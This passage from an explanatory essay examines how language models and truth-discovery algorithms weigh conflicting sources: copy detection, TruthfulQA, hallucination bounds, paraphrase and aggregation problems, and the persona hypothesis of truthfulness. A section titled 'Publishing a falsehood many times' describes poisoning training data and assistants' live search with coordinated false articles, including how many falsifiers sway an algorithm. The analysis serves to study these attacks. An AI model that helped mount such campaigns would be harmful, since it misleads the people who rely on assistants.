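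We can work through one round on the table, leaving out similarity and setting γ to 0.3, the value Dong and colleagues used in their tests. An answer with one supporter gets a confidence of 0.62, and one with three supporters gets 0.81. Averaging the confidences of each source's answers gives C and D new trust scores of 0.83, while A, the only source with no mistakes, drops to 0.76. In the next round C and D have more influence than A, which further raises the confidence of their wrong answers. Dong and colleagues report that TruthFinder eventually accepts all of C's answers.

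If a method weights sources by agreement and doesn't account for copying, a source that many others have copied looks reliable because they agree with it. In a simulation where 80% of the sources were copiers, Dong and colleagues found that weighting sources by estimated accuracy alone did worse than a simple vote.

### Detecting copies through shared mistakes

A shared mistake is much better evidence of copying than agreement alone, which is weak evidence because both sources may have got the answer right. Teachers use the same reasoning when two students hand in the same wrong answer to a hard problem.

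Dong and colleagues turned this into probabilities. For their main test on real data, they assumed that an independent source is wrong 20% of the time, that each question has 100 possible wrong answers, and that a copier copies 80% of its answers. These settings imply the following probabilities for any one question.

| What two sources do | If independent | If one copies the other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
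| Give the same true answer | 0.64 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| Give the same false answer | 0.0004 | 0.160 | 400 |
| Give different answers | 0.3596 | 0.0719 | 0.2 |

When two sources share a true answer, copying between them is only slightly more likely, but a shared false answer multiplies the odds of copying by 400. Each disagreement divides those odds by five.

The algorithm then reduces the votes of likely copiers but doesn't remove them, since a copier may have found some answers itself. For example, suppose three sources give the same answer and each pair has a 40% chance of involving copying. The first source gets a full vote, the second 0.68 and the third 0.46, for a total of 2.14 instead of 3.

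To identify a shared mistake, the algorithm needs an estimate of which answers are false, so it again alternates between estimating the truth and estimating who copied. In the first round on the table of researchers, it has no estimate of the truth and treats any agreement as a sign of copying. It puts the probability of copying at 0.99 among C, D and E, but also at 0.87 for A and B. With the suspected copiers' votes reduced, MSR now wins for Dewitt, and Google narrowly wins for Halevy, by 1.3 votes to 1.24. In the second round, A and B share only answers that the algorithm now counts as true, so the probability that one copied the other falls to 0.18, and Google's lead grows to 1.85 votes against 1.25.

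Carey is still wrong. UCI and AT&T each have one vote and BEA has 1.25. Fixing this takes weights for accuracy as well as the correction for copying. A second version of the algorithm estimates both, and its estimates of accuracy change over the rounds like this:

| Source | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 11 | Actual share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
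| C | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| E | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

By the fourth round, A has enough weight that UCI outscores BEA, even though no other source gives UCI. The final estimates are surprisingly close to the real values, given that the algorithm used only the pattern of agreement and no correct answers.

Dong and colleagues made up this example to illustrate their method, so we would expect the method to work on it. They also used the method to work out who wrote each book in 24,364 listings from 877 online bookstores, and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A simple vote got 71 right. Accounting only for the bookstores' accuracy raised this to 79, accounting only for copying between them raised it to 83, and accounting for both raised it to 87. Also letting similar lists of names support each other raised it to 89.

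The simple vote got 29 books wrong, and for 23 of them, the winning list left out an author. Bookstores apparently tend to drop coauthors to save space or effort, so their errors don't scatter evenly, even on a question as plain as who wrote a book. Restricting the vote to the ten bookstores that others seemed to copy most didn't help either, as it got 58% of the books right.

Waguih and Berti-Équille compared twelve truth discovery algorithms on simulated and real data, and none consistently beat the others.

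### Scoring web pages by their facts

In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google applied truth discovery to more than two billion web pages, extending their earlier work on facts from the web. They used 16 programs to extract 2.8 billion simple facts from the pages, in a form like (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). They then estimated how often each page was right, which produced scores for about 119 million pages.

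The main problem was that the programs extracting facts from web pages made far more errors than the pages did. In one example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it. But the five programs that read these pages produce 12 reports of each answer, so counting reports gives a tie. The solution was to estimate the programs' reliability separately from the pages'. Three of the programs mostly agree with each other, so the model treats many of the "Kenyan" reports as misreadings by the other two.

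The resulting scores were almost uncorrelated with PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on links. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The researchers also checked 100 sites with high accuracy scores by hand. They judged 85 trustworthy, and only 20 of those had a PageRank above 0.5. Choosing training pages by popularity would therefore give a developer a quite different set of pages than choosing them by accuracy.

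The method has two limitations for use on training data. It worked much better when the researchers set the starting scores using Freebase, a database of known facts, than when it relied on agreement alone, though Freebase also supplied many of the answers they used for checking. They also left out copy detection because nobody had managed to run it on billions of pages, so their model counts a site that scrapes its facts from another as an independent source.

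### Does a language model take a vote?

Ordinary pretraining counts reports in a sense, because frequency matching gives each answer a probability that depends on how many documents contain it. But it has no step that estimates how accurate each source is. Owain Evans, one of the creators of TruthfulQA, has built on a suggestion by the AI researcher Andrew Trask to describe how this counting could work as a vote.

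Suppose the model has memorized its training documents. When someone asks it a question, every passage that resembles the question counts toward whatever came next in that passage, and closer matches count more. An answer that many passages share therefore outweighs wrong answers that differ from one another. Post-training for truthfulness then adds weight to the kinds of passages that tended to produce truthful answers. On this account, a model that immediately answers that Fermat's Last Theorem is true is relying on the people who wrote about the theorem, as most humans who believe it do, and hasn't checked the proof.

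Evans presents this as a simplification and gives several reasons to doubt it. Something has to measure how closely a passage resembles the question, and the explanation is circular if the language model does the measuring, so he suggests using a simpler model. A vote also can't produce an answer that no document contains, yet language models can solve elementary math problems they have never seen. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning can change the answer, which makes the voting explanation less relevant to assistants that do this routinely. And if nearly all the human answers on a subject are bad, the result of the vote will be bad too.

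DeepMind's RETRO works somewhat like this by design. It looks up stored passages that resemble the text it is continuing and bases its predictions partly on them. It predicted text about as well as GPT-3 with 25 times fewer parameters. This makes it more plausible that a model could work this way, but it isn't evidence that ordinary models do so internally.

Truth discovery picks a single winner, but a model that matches frequencies doesn't. In the example of 100 reports where the truth leads by 40 to 6, a model that picks answers at random in those proportions will be right 40% of the time, no better than the average reporter. It benefits from the vote only if something makes it choose the most probable answer. Developers can do this when they run the model, as Lin and colleagues did in their main test of GPT-3. Post-training can have a similar effect, as in the mirror example.

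The weights also differ. Truth discovery gives more weight to accurate sources, while in Evans's picture passages count for more if they resemble the question. A question worded like a conspiracy forum post will resemble those posts more than an encyclopedia, so the posts will count for more even though they are less accurate. Post-training can partly correct this, but only where it has taught the model which kinds of text to rely on.

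Deduplication detects some copying by comparing wording, so it can miss a rumour that a thousand people have put in their own words. The method of Dong and colleagues looks for shared mistakes and could discount such a rumour.

### Questions on which the errors agree

If counting reports works only when sources make different errors, a model that imitates text should do well on ordinary trivia and badly on popular misconceptions. TruthfulQA, a set of questions about misconceptions from Lin and colleagues, gave some early evidence about this. GPT-3's answers included claims that coughing can help stop a heart attack, that cracking your knuckles may cause arthritis and that first cousins can't marry in California.

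TruthfulQA also tested models on a second set of questions, which had the same form but didn't involve misconceptions. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones on this set and worse on the main one. That is roughly what the voting argument predicts, since matching the training text more closely helps when the most common answer is true and hurts when it's a myth.

Small models may also have avoided some mistakes by being unhelpful. The test counted "No comment" as truthful, and the larger models gave more informative answers. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 87% of the human participant's. But evasion can't be the whole explanation, because the larger models still did worse in a multiple-choice version, where the researchers only compared the probabilities of true and false answers. No model did significantly better than guessing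 in that version.

These results are now out of date. Models that other laboratories tested soon after TruthfulQA came out did better than the original ones, although still well below the human participant. A high score today would be hard to interpret, because the questions and answers have been online since 2021 and a newer model may have trained on them. A better test would use misconceptions that became popular after the model's training cutoff, or present old ones in unfamiliar forms.

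### Publishing a falsehood many times

Anyone who knows that reports are being counted can try to add to the count. Dong and colleagues simulated this by adding falsifiers to a group of 25 honest sources. One falsifier made up its data and the rest copied from it, and they all gave the same false answer to each question they targeted.

If the falsifiers copied everything, even 1,000 of them couldn't change a single answer, because the algorithm detected the copying. If they copied 80% of their data and filled in the rest at random, changing one answer took about 500 falsifiers. If they copied only half, it took six. The most efficient strategy was for the original falsifier to be right about everything except the target. Then four falsifiers could change one answer, even with 80% copying, because the algorithm gave them a high weight for their accurate answers. Changing five answers at once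 this way took more than 700, since each additional false answer made them look less reliable.

A language model could pick up mass-published falsehoods in training or through live search, when an assistant looks up web pages while answering and adds them to its context.

Deduplication doesn't remove rewritten articles from training data, and language models have made rewriting much easier. The effect of these articles depends on what else is on the web. If 1,000 articles make a false claim and 50,000 give the correct version, a model that matches frequencies would give the false claim a probability of about 2%. If only ten articles give the correct version, the probability would be about 99%. The easiest targets are therefore subjects that few people write about, such as a local official or a new company. The articles have no effect until a developer trains a model on them, but deleting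 them from the web afterward doesn't remove what the model has learned.

Search works much faster. An article published in the morning can appear in an assistant's answer that afternoon, and it stops appearing once the search engine drops it or the developer blocks the site. The number of articles matters less here than how highly the search engine ranks them, because the assistant reads only a few. If three of the five pages it reads belong to the same network, they can look like three independent reports. The model could discount them if it recognized the connection, but the people running such a network have a strong incentive to hide it.

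An auditor who finds that an assistant repeats a false story can't separate these effects without also asking the same questions with search turned off. If the false answers disappear, they came from search. If they remain, the model probably learned them in training, though it may have learned them from ordinary people who spread the same rumour rather than from the network. Dates also help, because a model can't have learned about a story in training if the story first appeared after its training data ends. To show that the network's articles caused the effect, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the articles and one without, which is affordable for small models but rarely for the large ones that most people use.

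## Why ideas are harder to count than items

Truth discovery starts from tidy data, such as a table of where five computer scientists work. Whoever made the table has already decided what the question is, which answers to treat as the same, and that only one answer can be right. Nobody has made those decisions for the web, and they are especially hard to make for explanations, generalizations and arguments.

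### What a tally needs

Suppose ten web pages give a birthday for the same minor politician. Each page makes one claim about the date, so it's clear what to count. "4 March" and "March 4th" name the same day, and we can check that without knowing anything about the politician. A person has only one birthday, so a page that gives 4 March contradicts every page that gives another date.

A tally needs separate units, a test of whether two units are the same, and answers that exclude one another. Birthdays meet these conditions almost perfectly. The biggest problem is that a date like 03-04 means March 4 in the United States and April 3 in most of Europe. Kalai and colleagues avoided this by specifying the format when they asked DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model, for Adam Kalai's birthday. They asked for a date only if the model knew it, but it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

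### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues proved a result that gives us reason to expect such mistakes. For facts with no pattern behind them, like birthdays, a base model's error rate should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

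The proof builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If you pick a training example at random and search all the others for its fact, the search fails only if the fact appears once. The share of examples for which it fails, the singleton rate, therefore estimates how often the next example would contain a fact missing from the training data. A calibrated model assigns about that much probability to unseen facts. But it can't distinguish a true unseen birthday from the 364 false ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to errors.

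The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here err is the error rate, sr is the singleton rate, $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question *c* (364 for a birthday), *N* is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model is from calibrated. With a singleton rate of 20%, perfect calibration and 100 million examples, the error rate must be at least 18.0%. With a million examples this minimum falls to 7.7%, so the simple version of the result is accurate only for large training sets. The result also applies only to base models, since post-training can teach a model to answer "I don't know".

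The theorem assumes that the training data contains no errors, so it doesn't cover how a model weighs a true report against a false one. It explains why a model invents a birthday when the real one rarely appears in the data, but not why it might repeat a common rumour. Kalai and colleagues expect models trained on real data, which does contain errors, to make even more mistakes.

It also assumes that each question has one right answer and each fact can be written in only one way. An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, allowed for different wordings by merging all paraphrases of a statement into one meaning, according to Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. That assumes we can already tell when two statements mean the same thing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large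 language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, write that they "side-step" the problem of responses with "multiple vague claims" by working with an abstract set of errors. This is reasonable for a theorem, but a lot of writing about ideas consists of such claims.

The result has some experimental support, within its limits. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) found in controlled experiments that the share of facts seen once and the model's calibration together predicted hallucination. Giving selected training examples extra weight reduced hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. The paper concludes that removing duplicates doesn't always help, presumably because it can leave a model with one copy of a fact that it would have learned from several.

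However, repetition doesn't guarantee accuracy. Models rarely get the capital of a country wrong, but they are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though real ones tend to appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles. Their theorem allows for this because it sets a minimum error rate but no maximum that applies to every model.

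The singleton rate for ideas is unclear because it depends on how finely we divide meanings. Nearly every long sentence on the web appears only once in its exact wording, but almost no broad idea, such as "the government is to blame", appears only once. The rate for the same collection of documents could therefore be close to 100% or close to zero.

Ideas also follow patterns. Kalai and Vempala's theory treats every unseen statement as equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for strangers' birthdays. But a model can work out that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 without having seen that comparison. Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that scientific discoveries fall between these cases, since existing knowledge makes some new hypotheses plausible without settling them. In their theory, if each plausible hypothesis has an even chance of being true, a model will produce, on average, one hallucination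 for every discovery. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then checked the proposals against results from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models whose training data contained more facts seen only once made more discoveries. So an idea that appears in no document may still deserve some belief, but how much can't be determined by counting documents.

### From legal action to arson in five steps

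The 183 people in the New South Wales police announcement became 183 arsonists on Facebook. A series of small changes can turn the first claim into the second.

| | Wording | Why the change looks harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Police took legal action against 183 people for bushfire offences | |
| 2 | Police took action against 183 people for bushfire offences | Legal action is what police usually take |
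| 3 | Police caught 183 people for bushfire offences | Police act against people they have caught |
| 4 | Police caught 183 people for starting bushfires | Starting a fire is the obvious bushfire offence |
| 5 | Police arrested 183 people for starting bushfires | People who get caught usually get arrested |
| 6 | Police arrested 183 arsonists | An arsonist is someone who starts fires |

A busy editor might accept any one of these changes. But the first sentence is accurate, and the number in the last should be 24. Those 24 people had only allegedly lit fires on purpose.

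Tallying reports means grouping those that say the same thing. This works only if, whenever A matches B and B matches C, A also matches C. Matching reports by date meets this condition, but matching them by whether they say roughly the same thing doesn't.

Suppose ten documents use each wording, and we treat two wordings as the same if they are at most two steps apart. If we start a group from wording 1, it includes wordings 2 and 3, and the other three form a second group, so the count is 30 to 30. If we start from wording 3, its group includes everything except wording 6, and the count is 50 to 10. If we instead merge every wording with its neighbors, all 60 documents end up in one group, and the police announcement counts as a report of 183 arsonists. If we require exactly the same meaning, we get six groups of ten, which hides that most of these documents are about the same event.

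No version of the rule is obviously right. Someone studying how far the police announcement spread might want to merge all six wordings, while someone checking whether there were 183 arsonists has to separate them. With birthdays, the same grouping works for both purposes.

### Scope, degree and framing

Two documents can also seem to agree or disagree when they don't. The debate over minimum wages is a good example because much of it concerns details that a short summary leaves out.

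One article says that a higher minimum wage reduced employment among teenagers, and another says that it left total employment unchanged. Both can be right because they cover different groups of workers. If we shorten them to "minimum wages reduce employment" and "minimum wages don't reduce employment", a tally will count them as contradictory. The same happens when articles describe different countries, years or sizes of increase.

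Answers that differ in degree are hard to count because they overlap. Suppose that 35 articles say an increase eliminated many jobs, 25 say it eliminated a few, and 40 say it eliminated none. "None" is the most common answer, yet 60 of the 100 articles say that the increase eliminated jobs. The most common answer therefore depends on whether the person counting offers three answers or two. We could avoid this by taking the median of numerical estimates, as Galton did with the ox, but most articles about ideas don't give a number.

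Documents that agree on every fact can still frame those facts differently. "A third of affected firms cut staff" and "two thirds of affected firms kept all their staff" describe the same result if every firm did one or the other, so a logician would count them as one claim. But the writers probably chose those words to support opposite conclusions, and the sentences that follow will differ. A model trained to predict those sentences can predict them better by representing the two statements differently.

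It can be hard to say how many ideas a document contains. A book that argues against minimum wages for 300 pages might count as one report or as hundreds. If the book never states its main conclusion in a single sentence, a search for that sentence would find nothing.

### When majorities contradict each other

Even if we knew what every document claims, counting the claims one at a time could produce a contradiction. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Suppose three documents discuss a new minimum wage.

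| Document | Did it raise pay at many firms? | Do firms cut many jobs when they have to raise pay? | Did it cost many jobs by raising pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Document B says firms raised their prices instead of cutting jobs. Document C says most firms already paid more than the new minimum. Each document is consistent, but taking the majority view on each claim produces a contradiction: the law raised pay at many firms, firms cut many jobs when they have to raise pay, and the law did not cost many jobs by raising pay.

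Legal scholars had noticed the same problem in courts with several judges. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no voting rule can meet four conditions and always avoid contradictions when the claims are linked as they are here. The rule must accept any consistent set of opinions, count everyone equally, give a verdict on every claim, and decide each claim in the same way from the votes on that claim alone. Requiring a larger majority doesn't help, because the rule would then give no verdict on some claims.

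One solution is to vote only on the premises and infer the conclusion from them, which in this example means that the law did eliminate many jobs, but voting only on the conclusion gives the opposite answer. So even if everyone agrees about what each document says, someone has to choose which votes to count. Simple facts can create the same problem, as when the most common birth year, death year and age at death are inconsistent, but arithmetic makes that mistake easy to find.

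A model that matches frequencies doesn't have to contradict itself. If it had learned only from these three documents, it would give each premise a probability of two thirds and the conclusion one third, which is consistent. The contradiction appears when the model answers each question separately and always picks the most probable answer, which also lets it benefit from a vote. Writing out an argument could help. Once the model has written that the law raised pay, only documents A and B still fit, and they disagree on whether firms cut jobs. The model would then have no basis for stating the second premise confidently.

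### Counting names that appear together

Researchers can't read billions of documents to find out how often a model has seen a fact, so they count something simpler. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) counted an occurrence of a fact whenever its subject and object appeared in the same sentence. A sentence that mentions both the Boeing 747 and Boeing Commercial Airplanes counts as a statement of who makes the plane, even if it's about something else.

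Christoph and colleagues counted the sentences in English Wikipedia that matched each fact, trained eight small models on the same text, and gave the models multiple-choice questions. The models got between 26% and 33% right on facts with fewer than 1,024 matching sentences, and between 79% and 89% on the rest. For the best model, the curve they fitted to the results implies an accuracy of 19% after one matching sentence and 49% after a hundred. The count is crude, but it clearly measures something that matters for learning.

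A method that counts sentences containing both "Barack Obama" and "Kenya" would treat "Barack Obama was not born in Kenya" as a report that he was. This may cause few errors on Wikipedia, where editors mostly state facts directly. It would cause more on a forum where people argue about a conspiracy theory, since the people who reject the theory use the same names as those who believe it.

The count also depends on recognizing the names. A search for the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, misses sentences that call them "the team", while a search for "Buffalo" also finds the city and the animal. Gottesman and colleagues labeled the people, places and organizations on Wikipedia, including many that the text refers to only indirectly. When they used these labels to search for passages about a particular person, place or organization, over 97% of the results were correct. With an ordinary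 text search that included nicknames and ignored capitalization, as few as 27% were correct.

With the better labels, the number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer predicted a model's accuracy better than the popularity of their Wikipedia pages did. But as training went on, the largest model forgot some facts whose subject and answer had appeared together more than a thousand times, and learned others with ten or fewer such appearances. For the most frequent facts, the model did better when more of the passages used full names instead of pronouns or descriptions. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a model can learn more from one passage than from another that states the same fact.

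The method doesn't work for most ideas. Articles on both sides of the minimum wage debate contain the words "minimum wage" and "jobs", so counting sentences with both terms would measure how much people discuss the subject, not what they think about it.

### Splitting text into atomic claims

Another approach is to break a text into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this with biographies written by a language model. It checks each statement against a source such as Wikipedia and reports the share that the source supports. Unlike a single verdict on the whole text, this gives partial credit to a biography that is mostly right.

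Biographies suit this treatment because they consist largely of separate facts. Arguments lose more when they are split. A careless split could turn "Firms will cut jobs if pay rises too quickly" into "Firms will cut jobs", or drop the word "allegedly" from the police announcement. Even a careful split separates premises from conclusions, so counting the pieces can recreate the contradiction in the minimum wage example.

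Atomic claims also have no natural size. "Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had drifted" could be one claim about Wegener or four. If each piece counts once, an article that adds background details has more influence on the total than one that makes the same point briefly. Splitting a text also doesn't determine which pieces from different documents make the same claim, so the problem of paraphrases remains.

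### Clustering by mutual entailment

In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues dealt with paraphrases more directly. They asked a model the same question several times and put two answers in the same cluster if each entailed the other, meaning that if either was true, the other had to be true as well. Another language model judged whether this was the case. They then measured how widely the answers spread across clusters, using a quantity they called semantic entropy:

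$$H = -\sum_{c} P(c) \ln P(c)$$

Here *P*(*c*) is the probability of cluster *c*, which we can estimate as the share of answers in it. Suppose ten answers about the capital of France are all worded differently, but seven mean Paris and three mean Rome. Treating each wording as a different answer would give an entropy of 2.30 and suggest complete uncertainty. Grouping the answers by meaning gives 0.61. High semantic entropy is a sign that an answer may be made up.

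Farquhar and colleagues designed this method to detect unreliable answers, not to count how often claims appear on the web. If the training data mostly repeats a misconception, the model may give the same false answer every time, which results in an entropy of zero.

Using the same clusters to count reports on the web would create other problems. Strict entailment would prevent the gradual shift from legal action to arson, since "took action" doesn't entail "took legal action". But it would also separate many sentences that most readers would consider equivalent. "The increase cost many jobs" entails "the increase cost jobs", but not the reverse, so the two would land in different clusters even though both state that the increase cost jobs. A more lenient judge would merge such pairs, but could also accept each small step in the table.

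The order of the comparisons matters too. To save time, the method compares a new answer with one member of each existing cluster. This is safe only if two answers that mean the same as a third also mean the same as each other. That is usually true of short answers to a factual question, but if a lenient judge compared the six wordings about the fires, the clusters could depend on which wording came first.

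### Can a network do without counting?

No one has to sort sentences into groups before training a language model. A neural network turns each passage into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and uses it to predict the next token. Passages that continue in similar ways tend to end up with similar representations. When training adjusts the model to fit one passage, its predictions for similar passages change too. A thousand paraphrases of a rumour can therefore reinforce one another without anyone deciding that they are the same claim.

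Some evidence supports this. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were usually calibrated about the meaning of short answers, although training had rewarded them only for predicting tokens. In the experiment on Wikipedia, the fitted curve put accuracy at 12% even for facts whose subject and object never appeared in the same sentence. The counting method may have missed some sentences that stated those facts. Christoph and colleagues also suggest that the models made educated guesses from related facts, which they couldn't do by strictly tallying statements.

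Because the wordings in the table share representations, a model doesn't need a sharp boundary between the accurate claim and the exaggeration. A document that uses one wording can affect the others to varying degrees.

This can also spread support to claims that don't deserve it. Suppose each step in the table passes on 80% of a document's influence. If 100 documents use the accurate first wording and ten call the 183 people arsonists, the accurate documents add about 33 documents' worth of support to the exaggeration (100 × 0.8⁵). More than three quarters of its support would come from documents that never made the claim. Real networks don't follow such a simple rule. Training can teach them to separate the wordings if other text depends on the difference, such as articles that explain how many of the 183 people police had charged with deliberately lighting fires. If few documents explain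 this, training puts less pressure on the network to learn the distinction.

Giving similar sentences similar representations also doesn't solve the logical problems by itself. Two sentences can differ by a single "not" and appear in almost identical contexts, while a premise and its conclusion may share hardly any words. To handle scope, a model has to learn that a claim about teenagers doesn't contradict a claim about all workers. It may learn this from text that explains the difference.

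The network also doesn't store a count of the documents that moved it towards an idea. To get that count, researchers have to decide which documents express the idea, so they again have to decide which claims are the same.

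## How a model can group text by its source

Counting the documents that support an idea, however accurately, gives a medical journal the same weight as a seller of miracle cures. Although pretraining provides no list of reliable sources, it rewards a model for distinguishing a physician's writing from a cure seller's, just as it rewards distinguishing an encyclopedia from a novel. If physicians are also right more often, grouping text by author gives the model a rough guide to truth as a side effect.

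*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses the word "persona" for the traits, values and style that stay the same across one speaker's documents. Inferring a persona from the opening of a page can help a model predict the rest.

### Predicting a claim from its likely source

We can write the idea as a sum over the possible sources of a text:

$$p(\text{claim}\mid\text{context}) = \sum_{\text{source}} p(\text{source}\mid\text{context})\;p(\text{claim}\mid\text{source})$$

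Each source contributes the probability that it would make the claim, multiplied by the probability that it wrote the text.

Suppose that half the pages on a subject come from reliable sources, which give the true version of a claim 95% of the time. The other half come from unreliable sources, which give it 30% of the time. Before the model has read anything, the probability that a page will give the true version is 0.625. Then the page opens in a style that is four times as common among reliable sources. The odds that the source is reliable are now 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8, and the sum is

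$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.82$$

The claims on a page are also evidence of how reliable its source is. If an unreliable source makes a false claim 70% of the time and a reliable one 5% of the time, a claim that the model recognizes as false divides the odds that the source is reliable by 14. A claim that it recognizes as true multiplies those odds by about 3.2.

| What the model has read | Probability that the source is reliable | Probability that the next claim is true |
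|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Reliable style | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Reliable style, one true claim | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Reliable style, one false claim | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Reliable style, one false claim, three true claims | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Inferring the source lowers the loss here too. If every claim has one true and one false version, a model that always had the source would have an average loss of 0.40 nats per claim, compared with 0.66 for a model that did not use it.

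However, the 0.82 is a prediction about the page's next words. If the source is clearly unreliable, the best prediction is the false version, with a probability of 0.7. A model that groups text by source therefore gets better at imitating both reliable and unreliable authors, and something still has to steer it towards the reliable ones.

The formula also describes ideal prediction, and real models can depart from it. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested two models, Gemma and Qwen, with prompts that stated how often a predictor was right, then gave its answer to a multiple-choice question. Both models shifted towards that answer even when the stated reliability was 0%. Under Bayes' rule, which the table uses to update odds, they should have ruled that answer out.

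### The persona hypothesis

No website is right about everything, so a model that learned about each source separately would have little basis for judging a familiar source on a new subject. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando et al., 2023) proposes that models solve this problem by grouping sources. The BBC and the *New York Times* write in similar styles and agree on many facts, so a model can group them in one cluster. The paper uses the word "persona" for what the sources in a cluster have in common, so a persona in this sense is broader than that of a single speaker.

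According to the persona hypothesis, a model infers from the context whether a truthful or an untruthful persona produced the text, and continues accordingly. It can do this only if truthful authors have something in common besides being truthful. "Truthful" here means consistent with what most experts in a field agree on.

The test of the first part used Alpaca, a small instruction-following model from Stanford, and the TruthfulQA questions about misconceptions. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. Using only the activations up to the end of the question, the probe predicted whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful with an F1 score of about 65%, clearly better than guessing. The score rose as the model processed more of the question, but the probe could not predict truthfulness from the instructions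 that came before every question.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that the model infers a persona while reading, probably from the style of the question or from false assumptions in it. But the probe might partly have detected which questions were hard, since even a model that has never grouped text by author is likely to give a false answer to a question about a popular myth. The researchers checked whether the probe was just detecting topics that Alpaca was good at. It did better than chance within five of the six largest categories, so topic can't fully explain the result, but questions within a category can still differ in difficulty.

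In the second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which had no factual connection to the first group. For example, knowing that blood type doesn't affect personality doesn't help answer a question about climate. They also trained one version on false answers, and two on general question-answering data to see whether practice at answering questions was enough to make the answers more truthful. An automatic judge and the researchers rated the answers.

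| Fine-tuning data | Truthful on TruthfulQA, automatic judge | Truthful on TruthfulQA, human judges | Truthful on a separate set of misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

Fine-tuning on a fifth of the data worked as well as fine-tuning on four fifths, and the model also improved on whole categories left out of training. There were too few examples to teach it the answers, which fits the idea that fine-tuning mostly selects a persona the model already has.

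The results on the separate set are weaker evidence. The rise from 54.2% to 59.4% is well within the margin of error of about ten points either way. A model could also exploit patterns in TruthfulQA. As Joshi and colleagues point out, many of its questions rest on a false assumption, so "no" is often correct. Training on false answers did carry over to the separate set, where truthfulness dropped to 30.7%. The evidence that training on some falsehoods makes a model produce others is therefore stronger than the evidence that training on some truths makes it truthful in general.

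### An arithmetic world with and without a shared persona

Fine-tuning can't show where a persona comes from, because nobody controlled what Alpaca's underlying model was trained on. Joshi and colleagues therefore trained small models from scratch on equations by invented authors. Each equation began with its author's name and used made-up operators, each with one correct and one incorrect meaning. If an operator's correct meaning was addition and its incorrect meaning was subtraction, a truthful author would usually give 5 as the result for 3 and 2, and an untruthful author would usually give 1.

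In one version of this world, authors A and B were right at least 80% of the time on all four operators, and author C was right at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each of the three was truthful about only two operators, with little overlap between them. Both versions contained the correct meaning of every operator, but being right about one operator went along with being right about the others only in the first version.

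The training data also included four more authors, D to G, who used only the first three operators. The researchers asked the model to complete equations from these authors that used the fourth operator. In the world with a truthful persona, the model gave true answers for G, who had been truthful about the first three operators, and false answers for D, who had been untruthful about them. In the other world, it gave false answers for G, because the familiar author that G most resembled was untruthful about the fourth operator.

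The model thus stayed truthful on a new subject only when truthful authors formed a recognizable group. This is the best evidence for the second part of the hypothesis, because the researchers changed the training data and saw the model's behavior change with it.

They also used probes to look for the answers inside the network. In the world with a truthful persona, one probe could read off the true answer at least 91% of the time and another the false answer at least 79% of the time, whoever the author was. Probes for the result of an unrelated operation did much worse. So the model seems to compute both answers and then select one to match the author. If large models do the same, fine-tuning for truthfulness would only have to change which answer they select.

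The arithmetic world is much simpler than the web. Every equation comes with its author's name, while a model reading web text has to infer who is writing. Its true and false answers are equally easy to compute, and its truthful authors agree on almost everything. Real experts disagree with each other, and a chemist and a historian may never write about the same claim. In the experiment on Alpaca, the probe's accuracy varied by topic, and Joshi and colleagues take this as a hint that there may be several small truthful clusters instead of one. This is compatible with *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), which found that models have some internal signals of truth that apply across many domains and others that apply to only a few.

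### True statements that occur together

If false claims tend to appear near other false claims, a model might be able to group them without relying on style. Someone who writes that NASA staged the Moon landings is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. They set out to show that this pattern could be enough for a model to develop an internal signal of truth, even when true and false statements use the same kinds of words.

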